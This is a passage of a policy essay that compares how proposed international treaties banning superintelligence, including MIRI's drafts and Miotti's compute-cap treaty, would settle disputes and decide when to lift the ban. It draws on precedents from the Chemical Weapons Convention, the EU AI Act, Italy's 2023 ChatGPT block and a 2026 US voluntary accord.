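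An Executive Council of 15 governments oversees the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

Under Article XI, any member state can complain that another has broken the treaty. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can go to the council. The council can order extra monitoring, make the accused state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. If the accused government sits on the council, the draft does not bar it from voting on its own case, whereas the civil aviation council's rules would. The draft provides no appeal against the council's decision. The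 developer, the safety group and the resident in the hypothetical could not complain unless a government took up their case.

The number of votes needed to relax the ban depends on how the agency describes the change. An amendment to the treaty fails if any member state votes against it, so one government could keep the ban in force indefinitely. But the agency can instead propose a higher training limit, which the council can approve by a majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could be enough to raise the limit a thousandfold. The treaty would still forbid superintelligence, but it presumes that a developer is trying to build it only if the developer exceeds the limits without permission, so the presumption would not apply to a developer working under the new limit.

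A government that opposed the increase could argue that such a large change alters the treaty's purpose and therefore requires an amendment, but it would have to make that argument to the council that had just approved the increase.

The draft gives governments one right of appeal, against delay. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days to a report of a planned run between the two limits, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice, but a government can appeal "excessive delays" to the agency's director or the council. The draft has no similar appeal against a refusal, so the agency could end a dispute about delay by refusing the run.

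### A council of two

MIRI's own draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), keeps most of these articles but changes who decides. The council starts with only the United States and China, which can admit others later. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body.

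This draft no longer includes a right to appeal against delay. A training run between the two limits needs written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side can withhold approval, and a failure to reply counts as refusal.

The two governments could also lift the ban for everybody, because an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. France or India could recommend changes but could not vote on them, block them or appeal. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. These terms address the concern that a state could train a prohibited system during its notice period, but they apply equally to a state that leaves in protest because it thinks the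 ban has ended too soon.

Under the draft, a change fails if the council cannot agree on it. The ban therefore continues by default, so whichever country is behind in AI could keep it in force.

The consensus requirement works badly when one of the two countries is the suspect, because either China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own data centre, and probably a finding that it had cheated. The head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

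The council appoints the head of the technical body by consensus to a four-year term, renewable once, as the WTO did with its appeal judges. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. If MIRI's treaty lasted that long, it would need at least five appointments or renewals, and either country could block any of them. The technical body proposes new limits through its head, so an empty post could leave the existing limits in place.

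MIRI's draft makes up for the lack of a judge by letting governments act for themselves. The United States and China each run their own verification programme and receive all of the technical body's information. A government with credible evidence of a prohibited project can take protective action and have the council review it afterwards, though it should use force only as a last resort. If the United States bombed a data centre on mistaken evidence, it could probably veto a finding that it had acted wrongly.

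Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. In the July 2026 conference version of their report, they still wrote that the political will for such an agreement does not exist (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

### What the drafters took from the chemical weapons treaty

Both drafts borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members and has been in force since 1997. Under its Article XIV, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site in *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*, governments must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including referral to the ICJ if both sides agree. The convention's governing bodies can also ask the court for an advisory opinion, with permission from the UN General Assembly.

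MIRI's Article XI mentions neither possibility. Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that the convention encourages members to refer cases to the ICJ "as appropriate", but they don't explain why they left the court out.

Leaving out referral by agreement matters little, because two states can always agree to take a dispute to the ICJ. Leaving out the advisory opinion matters more, because a government cannot prevent one by refusing to be sued. A court could use an advisory opinion to say, for example, whether a thousandfold increase in the training limit requires an amendment. The opinion wouldn't be binding, but a council that ignored it would have to explain itself to the other members.

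Both drafts also reverse the convention's rule on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site where another government suspects cheating. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The council has 41 members, so an accused state would need 31 others to stop the inspection. The book's draft requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection, and MIRI's requires approval from both the United States and China.

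The convention's rule is much harder to block and would suit an AI treaty well, but it is untested because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear accusing a rival and finding nothing, or provoking an inspection of their own sites in return.

### Leaving the decision to scientists

Neither MIRI's draft nor the book's sets out the evidence that would justify ending the ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) does, proposing to prohibit AI systems that exceed 10²⁴ operations until an international agency obtains "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. This would be a certification decision with a named decision-maker and a standard of proof.

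However, the member states have only promised to negotiate about creating the agency. The agency would also do the research on controlling advanced AI, so it would judge its own work. Under the text, the agency "may" lift the limit, so a developer has no right to a decision even if the evidence is compelling. Another article bans human-level AI and superintelligence separately from the limit, and has no clause for ending that ban. If the agency lifted the limit, governments could therefore still disagree about whether anyone may build the systems it had declared safe.

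A court would not necessarily resolve that argument. Miotti's Article XII requires governments to negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice under Article 33 of the UN Charter. Those means include arbitration and courts, but a government that prefers the existing uncertainty can refuse both.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a conditional pause. Public AI safety institutes would test each model that uses more than a certain amount of computing power while it is being developed. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The recommendations include no appeal and no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes. If the British institute approved a model and the American one did not, the treaty would need some way to decide whether the pause applied.

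A developer might still be able to challenge a pause in its own country's courts, because they normally review the decisions of public bodies such as the national institute that ordered it. A foreign government would be less likely to get a hearing. The judges would also have to consider what the institutes can prove. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that its evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function", meaning that they cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe. That statement could be used by a developer disputing a finding of danger or by the safety group disputing a finding of safety.

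Some advocates would leave such details for later by starting with a framework convention, which sets out general duties and lets its members add specific rules in protocols. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed one for AI in 2024. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Governments might sign a general text sooner than one with a strong court, but they may then never create the court. Members of the 1992 UN climate convention agreed to adopt an annex on arbitration "as soon as practicable" and still have not done so.

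The table compares the four proposals whose terms on disputes are clearest.

| Proposal | Who may complain, and to whom | Independence of the judges | The ban during a dispute | Who can block a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book's draft | Member states, to a council of 15 governments | None: members represent governments | The council's latest limits apply | Six council members, by staying away |
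| MIRI's draft | Member states, to the United States and China | None: members represent governments | The existing limits apply until both agree to change them | The United States or China |
| Compute-cap treaty | Member states, to each other | Depends on the method they choose | No rule | Either side |
| Conditional treaty | No procedure | None provided | No rule | No ruling to block |

None of the four suspends a decision to lift the ban while somebody challenges it. If the 15-member council raised the training limit, developers could start work the same day.

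### Are councils faster than courts?

The drafters argue for a council mainly because it could act quickly. The convention gives an accused government ten days to answer a request for clarification. The book's commentary, *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, explains that the drafters halved this period because of "how quickly digital developments can propagate", and that even five days may be too long. Scher and colleagues add that a quick process might persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack a suspected data centre.

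But both drafts set deadlines for the accused government and none for the council's ruling. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it took four years to penalize Syria for a chemical attack. Syria's air force used chemical weapons in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and the convention's investigators attributed the attacks to it in April 2020. That July the convention's council condemned Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this opened the way for members to hold another member accountable for a major breach, for the first time in the treaty's 23 years. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

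Part of that delay arose outside the council, because the investigators were examining attacks in a war zone and Russia had used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an earlier inquiry. An AI council with its own inspectors might be faster. But a council of governments also has to assemble a majority, and a council of two rivals may never reach a decision.

Courts can act quickly. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop the United States from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen who had not been told of his right to contact his consulate. The court ordered a delay the next day. Arizona executed him anyway within hours, and in 2001 the court ruled that its order had been binding. At the Olympic Games, arbitrators from the Court of Arbitration for Sport normally decide a case within 24 hours. An AI tribunal could order a pause within a day and examine the evidence afterwards,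 though whether a data centre is hiding a training run is a harder question than those the sports arbitrators usually face.

The argument that courts are too slow is also much weaker for decisions to lift the ban than for suspected cheating. A secret training run might finish within weeks, so somebody has to act before a court could hear the full case. When a council wants to lift the ban, the ban can stay in force and protect people while judges examine the decision for six months. That delay has drawbacks, but the council's own discussions would probably have taken longer. A treaty could therefore let the council deal with suspected cheating and let a court review decisions to lift or retain the ban.

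The drafters' stronger reason for a council of two is that the United States and China lead in AI and may refuse to join a treaty they don't control. Scher and colleagues also think the agreement will be easiest to adapt if few governments have to approve changes. They argue that consensus makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits. That is true if only one of the two governments wants to relax them. If developers in both countries lobbied successfully for a higher limit, no other government could stop the increase.

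### Court review under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act restricts powerful models, and the EU courts can review how the European Commission applies those restrictions. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer should have standing to challenge that decision in the General Court, because the decision concerns it individually.

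The Commission can also designate other models as posing a systemic risk. A developer can ask it to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons, and again six months after each decision to keep the designation. An AI statute could copy this rule to prevent a barred developer from applying repeatedly, while still allowing old refusals to be reconsidered. But the act gives only the developer this right. If the Commission removed a designation too soon, a safety group challenging the removal in court would face the strict EU test for standing.

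Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the courts would probably treat the request as a decision they can review. They would examine the request, including any judgement that the model is too dangerous to sell, only for legal faults and manifest errors. The developer would get something close to a merits appeal against the fine, because the act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase it.

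The act has a separate procedure for national restrictions on AI systems. If one country's authority takes a dangerous system off its market, other countries and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody objects, the act treats the restriction as justified and it stays in place by default, much as it would under a cautious AI treaty. If there is an objection, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide, and the national authority must withdraw the restriction if the Commission finds it unjustified.

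The EU AI Act itself bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned uses needs changing, but only the EU's legislators can change it. Nobody certifies that a banned use has become safe, so a developer has no such decision to challenge.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy has already restricted ChatGPT and let it return once OpenAI met stated conditions. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

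On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month before it would suspend the order. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It also had to submit a plan for a proper age-verification system, which it could introduce later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began.

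OpenAI could have challenged the order in an Italian court, but it chose to comply, which was probably faster, so no judge ruled on whether the Garante was right to impose or lift the block. The restriction ended quickly because the conditions were specific and OpenAI could meet them. The Garante could also accept a promise about age verification because it could penalise OpenAI later. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million over how it handled personal data, and OpenAI said it would appeal. An AI commission could set equally specific conditions for paperwork and inspections, but it should not lift a ban in return for a promise to solve the shutdown problem later.

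### A voluntary accord in the United States

The United States has so far chosen voluntary commitments over bans. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

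The accord contains no ban, so no official has to decide whether to lift one. If an auditor approved a dangerous system, a safety group could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to cancel the approval, because a private auditor is not a federal agency. A company that falsely claimed to be following the accord might face a consumer-protection case or a claim from its investors. The court would decide whether the company had misled people, and the company could comply with the ruling by correcting its statement and continuing to build the system.
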